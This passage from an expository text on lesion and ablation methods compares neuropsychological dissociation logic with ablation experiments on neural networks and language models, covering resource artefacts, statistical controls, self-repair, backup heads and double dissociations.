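A classical dissociation is the best evidence of the three, because a patient who performs normally on a task has presumably kept whatever the task requires. Ablation studies of models more often find strong dissociations, in which both scores fall but one falls much further, and these are harder to interpret.

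### How identical damage lowers two scores unequally

Bullinaria (2005) explains in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* that two tasks can depend on the same resource to different degrees. The resource might be a patient's attention or the general quality of the signals inside a network. Damage to it can impair one task much more than the other, and researchers call the resulting difference a *resource artefact*.

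Suppose each question has a *margin*, the amount by which the evidence for the right answer exceeds the evidence for the wrong one. The answer is right whenever the margin is above zero. Within each task, margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and they average 2 on task A and 1 on task B. The table shows what happens when damage lowers every margin by the same amount.

| Reduction in every margin | Task A | Task B | Gap in points |
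|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 13.6 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 50.0% | 34.1 |
| 1.5 | 69.1% | 30.9% | 38.3 |
| 2 | 50.0% | 15.9% | 34.1 |
| 3 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 13.6 |

As damage increases, accuracy on both tasks falls along the same S-shaped curve, but task B starts further down it. The curve falls slowly at first, because most margins are still well above zero, and is steepest at 50%. Reducing every question's margin by 1 therefore lowers accuracy by 13.6 points on task A and 34.1 on task B. Dividing by the original scores doesn't remove the difference, since task A loses 14% of its original accuracy and task B loses 41%.

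The gap in scores is widest at intermediate levels of damage. Researchers who publish their most striking patients, or report the level of ablation with the clearest effect, will tend to select the cases where a resource artefact is largest.

Bullinaria's simulations show the same thing in trained networks. One network had 100 units in its middle layer and learned 200 regular items, which followed consistent rules, and 20 irregular ones. During training, half of each kind appeared 20 times as often as the other half. Regular and frequent items had the largest margins and survived the most damage. The results were similar whether Bullinaria removed units, removed connections or scaled down all the weights. Random damage therefore produced a dissociation between regular and irregular items, even though no part of the network was reserved for either.

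The curves for frequent irregular items and rare regular items crossed, so which type was more impaired depended on the severity of the damage. This raises the question of whether a double dissociation, in which two patients have opposite deficits, could arise from differences in severity.

Chance can also produce a difference in scores. In a version of the network with only 30 middle units, single units had such large effects that removing a few could cause a convincing dissociation in either direction. These dissociations disappear in larger networks, where each unit contributes less.

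### Comparing a patient with healthy people

In *Illusions of Normality*, Laws reviewed 33 case studies of category-specific deficits and found that 22 had only compared the patient's two scores with each other. This comparison can mislead if healthy people also find one category easier. The invented patients below took a test on which healthy people average 90% for living things and 70% for nonliving things.

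| Patient | Living | Nonliving | Apparent deficit | Points below the healthy average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | Neither category | 30 living, 10 nonliving |
| 2 | 70% | 50% | Nonliving things | 20 living, 20 nonliving |
| 3 | 65% | 55% | Nonliving things | 25 living, 15 nonliving |

Patient 3 seems to have a deficit for nonliving things but has lost more points on living things. Laws calls this a paradoxical dissociation and reports that he and his colleagues found real patients with Alzheimer's disease who matched most of these patterns.

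Researchers can't assume which category healthy people find easier. In several of Laws's experiments with matched pictures, healthy people did better with living things. But in *No category specificity in Alzheimer's disease* (Moreno-Martinez and Laws, 2008), 30 healthy elderly people tested on matched items did worse with living things in all three tasks. So did 38 patients with Alzheimer's disease, but their category effect disappeared once the researchers used the healthy group's performance as a measure of difficulty.

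Even with scores from healthy people for comparison, researchers can find false dissociations if they only check whether a patient scores below a cutoff on one task and above it on the other. If 5% of healthy people score below the cutoff on each of two unrelated tasks, about 9.5% will score below it on exactly one and so appear to have a dissociation. A patient who scores just below one cutoff and just above the other would also appear to have one, despite being almost equally impaired on both tasks.

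The statisticians John Crawford and Paul Garthwaite therefore added a requirement: the difference between the patient's scores must be unusual compared with the same difference in healthy people. If both tasks use the same scale, the test is

*t* = (*d* − *m*) / (*s* × √((*n* + 1)/*n*))

Here *d* is the patient's score on one task minus the score on the other, *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of that difference in the healthy group, and *n* is the number of healthy people. The researcher compares *t* with a t distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom.

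Suppose ten healthy people name an average of 32 of 40 animals and 30 of 40 tools, so *m* is 2, and *s* is 3. A patient names 20 animals and 25 tools, so *d* is −5. This gives a *t* of −2.22, and about 5.3% of healthy people would have a difference at least this unusual, which is just above the usual 5% threshold. If the researcher had treated the mean and standard deviation of the ten people as exact, the figure would have been 2%, and the patient would have seemed to show a clear dissociation.

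When the tasks use different scales, or healthy people vary more on one than the other, the researcher first converts each score into standard deviations from the healthy average. The test must then be corrected because those standard deviations are also estimates. *Evaluation of Criteria for Classical Dissociations in Single-Case Studies* (2005) reports simulations in which the older criteria often found dissociations in healthy people, while Crawford and Garthwaite's criteria rarely did. *The R package singcar*, a guide to software for such tests, adds that the most convincing evidence would come from testing the patient on several tasks on more than one occasion.

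This test doesn't rule out a resource artefact, because it compares the patient with people who have no damage. In the example with margins, identical damage widened the gap between tasks from 13.6 to 34.1 points. If the gap in healthy people had a standard deviation of 5 points, the wider gap would count as a clear dissociation. It is better to compare the patient with others who are equally impaired overall but have different damage. Lambon Ralph and colleagues came close to this when they compared encephalitis patients with semantic dementia patients who had similar overall comprehension.

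### Healthy scores close to 100%

A test can also be too easy to show which category healthy people find harder, which is called a *ceiling effect*. If margins average 5 on one task and 3 on another, healthy people score almost 100% on both, and the tasks seem equally difficult. Damage that lowers every margin by 3 then reduces the scores to 97.7% and 50.0%. The patient seems to have a classical dissociation even though the damage was the same for both tasks.

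Only seven of the 33 studies that Laws reviewed used healthy people's scores in their analysis. None compared a patient with a well-matched healthy group that scored below ceiling on matched items. Hillis and Caramazza usefully gave J.J. and P.S. the same pictures, but they did not test healthy people on them.

Laws and his colleagues examined the effect of ceilings by giving Alzheimer's patients two sets of pictures. Healthy people scored close to 100% on the standard drawings. On the other set, they scored well below that and did equally well with living and nonliving things. Testing with the easier standard drawings exaggerated the number of deficits for living things and missed some for nonliving things. Some patients had opposite deficits on the two sets.

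In a reply to Laws, Marshall and Gurd argued that extreme cases don't need controls. The calculation with margins supports them in J.B.R.'s case. Suppose he could have identified 99.9% of the pictured objects before his illness, and uniform damage reduced this to 90%. The same damage would have left him with 6% of the living things only if he could have identified about 60% of them beforehand. That seems low for a healthy student, so a resource artefact is an unlikely explanation for his scores. That explanation is much more plausible for patients with smaller differences. Laws accepts that category-specific deficits may exist, and disputes only whether the published cases demonstrate them convincingly.

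### Choosing a measure for a model

The intact model provides an exact baseline for the damaged one, but its scores on the two tasks may still differ. Accuracy is especially misleading near chance. If the intact model scores 30% on one set of four-option questions and 90% on another, the first score can fall only 5 points before it reaches chance.

A model can also be damaged without losing accuracy. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France while setting selected neurons to zero. With one neuron zeroed, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 74%. With two, the probability fell to 46%, but "Paris" was still the most likely answer, so accuracy on this question was unchanged. With three, it fell to 0.0005%, and more than 30,000 other tokens were more likely.

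Researchers can detect such changes with the *logit difference*, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. A *logit* is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The logit difference is much like the margin in the example, where it would have fallen by 1 on both tasks and shown that the damage was identical. Unlike a score of 100%, it also shows how close a model is to making errors.

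However, suppose an ablation halves every logit. A logit difference of 2 falls by 1, while a difference of 1 falls by only 0.5, so the easier task appears more impaired. A researcher who reports only the logit difference could describe this as a dissociation, even though the model's most likely answer to every question stays the same.

Perplexity measures how well the model predicts a whole text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Ratios are more informative than differences, since a rise from 5 to 10 and a rise from 50 to 100 both mean that the typical probability of the correct token has halved. Perplexity is more useful for measuring general damage than damage to a specific ability, because it includes many tokens that have nothing to do with that ability.

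If the dissociation appears in accuracy but not in the logit difference, unequal baselines may be the cause. Researchers should report both measures, along with the intact model's scores on each task.

### What a random-ablation control rules out

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, looked for neurons in Llama 3 that help it predict nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's next word and kept those that were often among the top contributors for a category. They then discarded neurons that showed no significant preference among the four categories, which left 5,228 of 458,752 (1.1%).

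The researchers disabled all of these neurons at once and gave the model 200 unfinished sentences for each category. On average, 41.2% of its predictions changed to a different grammatical category, compared with 3.6% when they disabled the same number of random neurons in each layer. The effect was largest for adjectives (59.2%) and smallest for nouns (22.3%).

The random control shows that disabling 5,228 neurons at random doesn't have this effect. But it doesn't show that the chosen neurons serve grammar in particular. They may be important for prediction in general, and a model that produces nonsense will often replace an adjective with some other kind of word. The main results include no measure of overall damage, such as perplexity, and no test of an ability unrelated to grammar. Because the researchers disabled the neurons for all four categories together, the results also don't show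 a dissociation between, say, nouns and verbs.

Removing a few neurons can impair everything a model does. Qin and colleagues searched for such neurons by adding noise to a model's input and ranking neurons by how much their activations changed. They then zeroed the neurons in that order until perplexity rose at least tenfold. In Qwen2.5-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, this took three neurons. Perplexity rose from 10.23 to about 22,400, and the model scored zero on all seven benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, programming and factual knowledge.

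When Qin and colleagues instead zeroed up to 1,000 random neurons, perplexity rose only gradually. A researcher who had tested only mathematics could have concluded from the two results that the three neurons were specialised for mathematics. A random-ablation control would have supported this mistake, because random sets almost never include such neurons. If a model has three of them, a random set of 1.1% of its neurons will include all three about once in 700,000 draws.

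Saki Norouzi and colleagues may not have disabled these critical neurons. Qin and colleagues found that ranking neurons by activation or gradient size failed to identify the critical set, so a search for influential neurons can miss it. Measuring the damaged model's perplexity on ordinary text would show whether general collapse could plausibly explain the difference in scores.

### Varying and matching the severity of damage

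Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* that general damage could explain their main result. They used the activations of six language models to predict brain activity in 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. When they then zeroed the 1% of weights that mattered most across all three languages, the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity fell by an average of 60.32%.

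The damage was extreme, raising perplexity in one model from 6.75 to almost 3.8 million, so the activations may have become poor predictors of almost anything. Cui and colleagues note that zeroing random weights did less harm and that the losses were concentrated in language areas of the brain, but they accept that this doesn't fully answer the objection. The location of the losses is weak evidence because the intact models also predicted activity in those areas best, so a general decline would be most visible there.

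They also zeroed weights that were especially important for one language. This left the models much more capable, and in their example model, predictions worsened most for native speakers of that language. General damage is a less likely explanation of this pattern, although zeroing the same number of weights for each language doesn't guarantee equally severe damage.

Cui and colleagues recommend two further controls. One is a *dose-response curve*, which shows how performance changes as more of the network is ablated. Researchers can ablate increasing amounts of the network, both targeted and at random, and plot accuracy on one task against accuracy on the other. If the targeted components support performance in general rather than one task in particular, both kinds of ablation should follow roughly the same curve, even if targeted ablation reaches the same accuracies after removing much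 less of the network. In the example with margins, general damage that reduces task A to 84.1% always reduces task B to 50.0%. A targeted ablation that left task A at 84.1% but reduced task B to 20% would therefore have lowered task B by 30 points more than general damage would.

The other control matches the overall severity of the damage. The researcher ablates more and more random components until perplexity on ordinary text is as high as after the targeted ablation. The invented results below show why this control matters.

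| Ablation | Perplexity | Animals | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 500 targeted units | 15 | 50% | 80% |
| 500 random units | 10.1 | 89% | 90% |
| 20,000 random units | 15 | 70% | 80% |

Compared with ablating 500 random units, the targeted ablation seems to cause almost all of the 40-point loss on animals. But the severity-matched control shows that general damage could account for half of that loss and all of the loss on tools. The remaining 20 points are better evidence that the component matters especially for animals.

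One random set is not enough to establish this. The researcher should draw many severity-matched sets, calculate the gap between animal and tool scores for each, and check whether the gap after targeted ablation is unusual among them. Crawford and Garthwaite apply the same reasoning to patients, but here the controls are as badly damaged as the case.

Matching can be difficult when performance collapses suddenly. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, Qin and colleagues found that zeroing any three of four critical neurons raised perplexity from 17.9 to no more than 24.9, but zeroing all four raised it to about 1.6 million. If a targeted ablation causes a collapse like this, performance on both tasks may fall to chance, and no control can recover a difference between them. The researcher then has to ablate fewer components or weaken them only partly.

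Two ablations can also produce the same perplexity by harming different abilities, and ablating 20,000 scattered units may do a different kind of damage than ablating 500 influential ones. A useful additional control is to ablate components that are equally important for an unrelated ability. Han and colleagues could make such comparisons because they identified the most important units for each of 46 tasks.

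## Separating a component's contribution from the response of the rest

A dissociation that remains after these controls shows that the ablation impaired one ability more than another, but it can still mislead us about what the ablated component did. Damage may remove other functions besides the one being studied, or disrupt undamaged parts of the brain or network. An ability may also survive because something else takes over.

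### Functions that fail together

To find out where damage causes a deficit, researchers often compare brain scans from many patients. They divide the brain into small cubes called *voxels* and test, for each one, whether patients with damage there are more likely to have the deficit. This treats damage to one voxel as unrelated to damage elsewhere, but strokes follow the blood vessels and so damage certain voxels together. Suppose an ability depends on area A, and strokes that damage different parts of A all extend into the same spot in area B. Every affected patient then has damage at that spot, but no single part of A is damaged in all of them, so the method will wrongly attribute the deficit to B.

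Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014) measured how far such errors can displace a result in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*. Nobody knows for certain which damage causes a real deficit, so they simulated deficits for 581 real stroke scans. They chose a voxel, counted a patient as impaired if the stroke had reached it, and checked where the standard method located the ability. Across 90,469 voxels, the average error was 15.7 mm, which is enough to place a function in the wrong lobe. The error was 15.9 mm in a more realistic version, where damage to at least a fifth of an area caused the deficit 90% of the time.

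The errors tended to follow the blood vessels, so a larger sample would not cancel them out. In one simulation, damage to either the front tip of the temporal lobe or an area towards its back could cause trouble naming pictures. The standard method strongly favoured the tip, although the tip was the smaller area, and the centre of the region the method identified lay in neither. Errors of this kind may partly explain why real studies of picture naming have reported sites along much of the temporal lobe.

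A method that considered all the voxels together located both areas much more accurately. Such methods also performed better in the simulations in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* (2024). Mah and colleagues warn that the methods require hundreds or thousands of patients, far more than most studies have. In *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis* (2014), a reply to critics, Nachev argues that they are necessary even when an ability depends on a single area, because the problem lies in the structure of the lesions.

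Researchers can ablate any combination of a network's components, but ablating a whole unit can't separate its functions. If one unit responds both to animals and to French text, ablating it will impair the network on both. A researcher who tests only animals and tools may conclude that the unit supports knowledge of animals. Testing unrelated abilities might reveal the mistake, but adding more animals to the test won't. The researcher can also ablate the direction in activation space that carries information about animals, which may leave the unit's response to French largely intact.

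### Disturbances far from the damage

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) compared temporarily silencing Nif, a small region of the zebra finch brain, with destroying it. Nif sends signals to HVC, a region that controls the timing of song. When the researchers silenced Nif with a drug, the birds still sang, but their songs were so degraded that they resembled a young bird's first attempts. When the researchers destroyed Nif in other birds, those birds sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days later. They had not sung in between, so they can't have relearned their songs through practice.

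Recordings from HVC indicated that it could produce the song without Nif, but not immediately after losing a source of input. When the researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain, activity in HVC immediately fell, and some of the first songs afterwards were badly degraded. Over the next few days, HVC regained its usual pattern of activity without Nif, and the song recovered. The drug experiment alone would have suggested that Nif supplies part of the song.

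Otchy and colleagues found a similar contrast in rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. One rat did badly after an injection silenced a small part of its motor cortex. The researchers later destroyed a much larger part, and ten days afterwards the rat performed as well as before.

Doctors call the temporary effects of a lesion on distant regions *diaschisis*. Waiting for these effects to pass doesn't show what the damaged region did. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that an animal may recover because the region was never directly involved or because another region has compensated for its loss.

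Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, simulated damage to parts of the network formed by the cortex and the thalamus. They used data on the network's connections to work out how the loss of activity would spread, then applied the usual rules for inferring function from a lesion. Every rule, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures. They concluded that researchers need to know how the parts are connected, but that this isn't enough by itself.

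Researchers know every connection in an artificial network, but they test it immediately after the damage, when it is more like a bird whose Nif has just been silenced than a patient years after a stroke. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that ablating an attention head generally changes the output of the MLP block in the same layer. In tests on small transformers, the larger this indirect effect was, the less accurately the sum of the components' contributions predicted the damaged network's behaviour (rank correlation −0.83 across 39 ablations).

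Zero ablation can deprive later layers of input they depend on, much as silencing Nif deprived HVC of input. Mean ablation should disturb later layers less.

### Compensation over months or within a single run

Patients can also recover lost abilities. Over seven months, J.J. regained much of his ability to name things other than animals. A psychologist who first met him then would have seen a much milder deficit.

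Compensation is easier to demonstrate in animals because researchers can damage more than one region. *Methods matter*, a guide to lesion techniques, describes two brain structures that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Losing either one causes only a temporary deficit, but losing both causes a lasting one. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe a faster example in mice preparing to move. After researchers briefly silenced a region in one hemisphere, its preparatory activity quickly returned. When they silenced the region in both hemispheres, the activity didn't return before the mouse had to respond.

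Self-repair in a network happens much faster, within a single run, as later components respond to changed inputs. But an ability can also survive an ablation without any self-repair. Suppose a model names an animal correctly whenever the margin in favour of the right name is above zero. Without components P and Q, the margin is −2. In one version of the model, P and Q each add 3. In another, P adds 6, and Q adds 5 if P is missing and nothing otherwise.

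| Ablated | Margin if both normally contribute | Margin if Q is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 4 |
| P | 1 | 3 |
| Q | 1 | 4 |
| Both | −2 | −2 |

Both versions still name the animal after losing either component and fail only after losing both. A researcher who ablated one component at a time and recorded accuracy would conclude that neither mattered.

The two cases produce different margins. If both components normally contribute, ablating either one lowers the margin by 3, and ablating both lowers it by 6, the sum of the separate losses. If Q is a backup, ablating P alone lowers the margin by 1 and ablating Q alone has no effect, but ablating both still lowers it by 6. Only the backup case involves self-repair, because Q behaves differently when P is missing.

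### Backups and counterweights

In 2022, Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small while studying how it completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help to write "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the logit difference between the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times the damage of their separate effects added up.

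McGrath and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that later layers partly made up for an ablated attention layer, which they called the "Hydra effect". In 2024, Rushing and Nanda studied such self-repair more systematically and concluded that it is noisy and probably has no single mechanism. They attributed part of it to normalisation, in which the network rescales the residual stream to a standard size before passing it to a component. When an ablation removes a large contribution, this rescaling can make the remaining ones larger.

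Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is a common mechanism after all. They propose that some later components, which they call *counterweights*, already oppose an earlier one in the intact network, and that this opposition weakens along with the earlier component's signal. An ordinary ablation can't distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on, because it compares only two states of the network.

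Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps while four language models judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two units accounted for more than half of the total effect on the judgement. The researchers tested 81 later units and directions, and 68 responded reliably to changes in the signal from those units. Of these, 52 counteracted the signal and 16 passed it on.

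The responses were nearly linear. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the results at two strengths in between, with a typical error of 9% of a component's range. A backup that switched on only when the signal became weak enough would have shown no response at first, then a rise. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation the researchers checked.

These results are good evidence that counterweights exist, but they don't show how common counterweights are, because the researchers had selected components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The straight lines also held only within the normal range of the signal. On the sentences about Mary and John, seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

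Ablating a suspected backup in the intact network helps test whether it is actually a counterweight. In the example, ablating Q alone leaves the margin at 4 if Q is an inactive backup, but raises it to 5 if Q is a counterweight that normally subtracts 1.

### When methods disagree about the same component

Redundancy can also make two ways of disabling a component give opposite results. Khemais demonstrates this with a simplified model in which components' contributions add up. Suppose a model writes "is" if a score is above zero and "are" if it is below. Each of two components adds 1 to the score when the subject is "the key" and subtracts 0.5 when it is "the keys". These are the scores for "the keys".

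| Change to the model | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | "are" |
| Zero one component | −0.5 | "are" |
| Give one component its value for "the key" | +0.5 | "is" |
| Zero both components | 0 | No preference |

Copying an activation from another input is called *patching*, and counterfactual ablation is one use of it. Here it reverses the answer by changing the component's contribution by 1.5, the difference between its contributions on the two inputs. Zeroing removes only the 0.5 that the component contributes on this input, without changing the answer. A researcher would therefore judge each component decisive after patching it, but dispensable after zeroing it. Neither component reacts to changes in the other, so this disagreement is not self-repair, though it might resemble it.

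Information may also be spread over so many units that removing any one of them has little effect. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, trained a 125-million-parameter language model with some units that compute explicit combinations, such as "A but not B". One unit distinguished common words and punctuation, such as "the" and commas, from words with more specific content. Ablating it changed the model's loss by less than 0.001 nats, or about 0.1% in the typical probability of the correct token. But ablating the direction that carried this distinction across the layer did 148 times as much harm as ablating a random direction of the same size.

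The unit's activity therefore indicated a feature that the model used, even though it didn't need that unit. Oskin concludes that researchers who study redundant networks should ablate directions, since ablating units can seriously understate a feature's importance. Oskin's model has an unusual design, so the size of the difference may not be typical. Jiang found that ablating one direction can also fail to remove the information.

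### Joint ablation, freezing and restoration

*Joint ablation* means disabling several components at once, as in the last row of each table. The main difficulty is choosing which components to combine. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) could lesion a network exhaustively because the network was small and only played an arcade game. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and newer models have many more.

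Gong and colleagues narrow the search by starting from components already known to be important. They ablate each of the other heads in turn, first in the intact model and then with the important heads removed, and measure the damage each time. The heads whose effect grows most are the most likely backups. For the three heads that help to write "Mary", this takes 284 evaluations of the model. The method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when heads were ranked by ablation in the intact model alone. Some of this success is unsurprising, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by how they changed after an ablation.

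The method can't find the important components itself, and the backups it finds may have backups of their own. Joint ablation also does more general damage. In Oskin's model, removing all the units that compute explicit combinations raised the loss by 5.16 nats, well above the total of about 3.5 from adding up the effects for each layer. But removing the same number of ordinary units raised it by 4.63, so much of the harm was not specific to the chosen units. Gong and colleagues controlled for general damage by removing other groups of three heads whose loss did about as much harm. With this control, the known backups ranked no higher than chance.

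*Freezing* prevents self-repair by holding later components at the activations they had in the intact run. If Q is a backup and the researcher freezes it before ablating P, Q still adds nothing and the margin falls from 4 to −2. This loss of 6 is P's own contribution. Without freezing, the margin falls by only 1, which is what the model loses in practice. The difference of 5 measures the self-repair.

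But freezing every later component can hide a real contribution. If P's only role is to pass a later head the information that "keys" is plural, freezing that head makes P appear useless. Freezing only the suspected backups, as Gong and colleagues did, is safer, but the researcher has to identify them first. The researcher also has to store activations from the intact run for every test item. And the frozen components no longer match the rest of the network, which may cause the kind of harm Li and Janson call spoofing.

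A *restoration test* starts with a network that has lost the ability and resets one component to its activation in the intact network. If the ability returns, that component is sufficient under those conditions. In the version of the example where both components normally contribute, restoring either P or Q raises the margin from −2 to 1, which shows the redundancy that single ablations did not reveal.

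But restoration can miss a backup if Q is normally inactive, because returning Q to its intact activation does nothing. To detect the backup, the researcher has to let Q respond to P's absence. Restoration can also exaggerate a component's importance when several components are each sufficient, since restoring any one of them may bring back the whole ability. To find out whether the model needs a particular one, the researcher still has to ablate the others.

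## Deciding what a double dissociation shows

Suppose ablating component P impairs a model's naming of animals, ablating Q impairs its naming of tools, and the results can't be explained by difficulty, severity or self-repair. Many neuropsychologists have treated a double dissociation like this as the best evidence that two abilities depend on separate systems. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) traces the argument to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who defined the term in 1955.

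Teuber started from the finding that damage to both temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. Even if the ability to tell them apart by touch survives, both abilities may depend on the same tissue, with sight being more easily impaired. Damage elsewhere that impairs touch but spares sight would be evidence against this explanation, and would suggest that each ability depends on an area the other doesn't need.

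This reasoning had an early success with two patients who had memory problems. After surgeons removed parts of his temporal lobes, H.M. could still repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. Most psychologists in the 1960s thought that information reached long-term memory through short-term memory, and H.M.'s case fitted that view. But K.F., who had suffered a severe head injury, learned new material normally even though he could recall only the first of two digits he heard. His case shifted support towards models in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through short-term memory.

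The argument depends on several assumptions. The mind must consist of partly independent components, and damage must be able to affect one without the others. Damage must not create new components or reorganise the old ones. Both patients must have had the same arrangement of components before their injuries. Two ablations of the same network meet this last condition, and fixed weights rule out lasting reorganisation, though not self-repair. The first assumption is harder to justify because it is close to what the researcher hopes to show.

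### Which scores have to cross

Two patients can have opposite deficits and still differ only in how severe their damage is. This can happen if performance on task A holds up under mild damage and then collapses as the damage increases, while performance on task B declines steadily.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with mild damage | 90% | 60% |
| Patient with severe damage | 10% | 30% |

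The first patient does better on task A than on task B, and the second does better on task B than on task A. But the first patient outperforms the second on both tasks, so different amounts of damage to one system could explain both patients' results.

Shallice showed that comparing the patients with each other avoids this problem. The first patient must do better than the second on task A and worse on task B. If more damage to a system never improves performance, no difference in severity can produce that pattern. J.J. and P.S. meet the requirement, because J.J. named far more of the animals and P.S. named far more of most other things.

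### Reversed associations

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, objected that a single process can produce a double dissociation. For example, a model might have a component that pushes it towards answering yes. Strengthening that component would raise accuracy on questions whose answer is yes and lower it on the rest, while weakening it would do the opposite. The scores would cross, as in a double dissociation, even though only one bias had changed.

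Davies describes a real network that behaved somewhat like this. Christopher Kello and colleagues varied a single setting that multiplied the input to all the middle units. At low values the network did better with new items than with exceptions to the rules it had learned, and at high values it did better with the exceptions.

Dunn and Kirsner proposed that researchers look instead for a *reversed association*. This means that two scores move in the same direction between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, set out the reasoning. If both tasks depend on a single process *p*, then

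score on A = *g*₁(*p*) and score on B = *g*₂(*p*)

If each function either only rises or only falls as *p* increases, the two scores must always move together or always move in opposite directions. Finding both patterns rules out a single process of this kind.

One of the comparisons can be with the intact network. In the earlier example of a double dissociation, ablating P lowered both scores, animal naming from 90% to 30% and tool naming from 90% to 85%. Animal naming was higher after ablating Q than after ablating P, while tool naming was lower. Together, these comparisons show a reversed association, but only if the small drops to 85% are real. If the spared scores had stayed at 90%, too much or too little of a single bias could still explain the results.

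A reversed association only rules out a single process behind both tasks. Two processes could still both contribute to each task. Dunn and Kirsner thought that the processes had to be independent, but Kadlec and van Rooij found a counterexample. Suppose the score on task A is *p*₁ + *p*₂, and *p*₂ always equals −*p*₁². As *p*₁ increases from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8, the score rises from 0.16 to 0.25 and then falls back to 0.16. If the score on task B rises with *p*₁, the two scores move together at first and then in opposite directions, although *p*₁ completely determines *p*₂. Nobody doubts that a language model contains more than one process, so we learn little about how it names animals and tools by ruling out a single process.

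### Opposite deficits from shared machinery

Two tasks can doubly dissociate even when they share almost all their parts. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, gives the example of one person who is allergic to prawns and another who is allergic to peanuts, though both foods pass through the same digestive system and only some fine chemical detail differs. Backups can also produce a double dissociation, even when two tasks normally use exactly the same parts. For example, someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write on a blackboard, while someone with injured legs can write from a chair but can't pick fruit.

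David Plaut produced such a result in a network in 1995, while trying to explain two patients with opposite reading problems. C.A.V. could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while P.W. could read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. Plaut trained his network to go from the letters of 40 words to their meanings, and from the meanings to their sounds. Bullinaria reports that it had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning, and ten in each of the layers between and beside them. Some of these were "clean-up" units, which exchanged signals with the meaning units and turned a rough first version of a word's meaning into the exact one.

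In Plaut's network, removing 20% of the connections from the letters to the next layer severely impaired abstract words and largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units impaired concrete words more. Plaut had given concrete words more features, so they came to rely on the clean-up units, which could correct a poor first version of a word's meaning. Abstract words had fewer features and depended more on that first version being good. Every connection took part in reading both kinds of word.

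Bullinaria replies that Plaut's two sites did different jobs, so the dispute is partly about whether to call them modules. The point is fair, and it also applies to Farah and McClelland's network, where damage to the visual units and damage to the functional units produced opposite deficits for living and nonliving things. The double dissociation in both networks reveals a real division, but the scores wrongly suggest that the division is between categories.

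The reply doesn't cover another of Plaut's results. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) write in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* that random lesions at either of his sites could cause either deficit, depending on which connections the lesions removed. They looked for the same effect in a simpler network, with 51 letter units linked directly to 113 meaning units, which were also linked to one another. They trained ten networks on 80 words and made ten copies of each, giving 100 simulated patients. They then removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections at random.

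Damage between letters and meanings usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some networks did worse with concrete words. Damage among the meaning units almost always harmed concrete words more. Malharin and colleagues count the first result as a double dissociation at a single site, because the classic argument requires only one patient with each pattern. Their standard is lenient because they counted any network whose output was further from the correct meanings for one kind of word than for the other, without testing whether the difference was larger than chance would produce. If the differences for 100 networks are scattered around a small average, some will fall on the other side of zero.

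### Small networks and large ones

Size matters too. In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Bullinaria and Chater (1993) trained a network with 16 middle units to copy eight binary digits, except that for 32 of the 256 possible inputs it had to reverse the last three digits. The table shows the errors after different kinds of damage.

| Damage | Errors on the 224 regular items | Errors on the 32 exceptions |
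|---|---|---|
| Removing one middle unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Removing another middle unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Cutting one connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Cutting another connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| Scaling all weights equally | 0.0% | 96.9% |

Removing single units or connections caused deficits in both directions, while scaling all the weights harmed only the exceptions. The researchers then tried untrained networks with random weights. In 806 of 10,000 trials, they found a statistically significant difference between the errors on the two kinds of item, when chance should have produced no more than about 100. The test treats errors as independent, but a single weight affects many items at once, which probably explains the excess.

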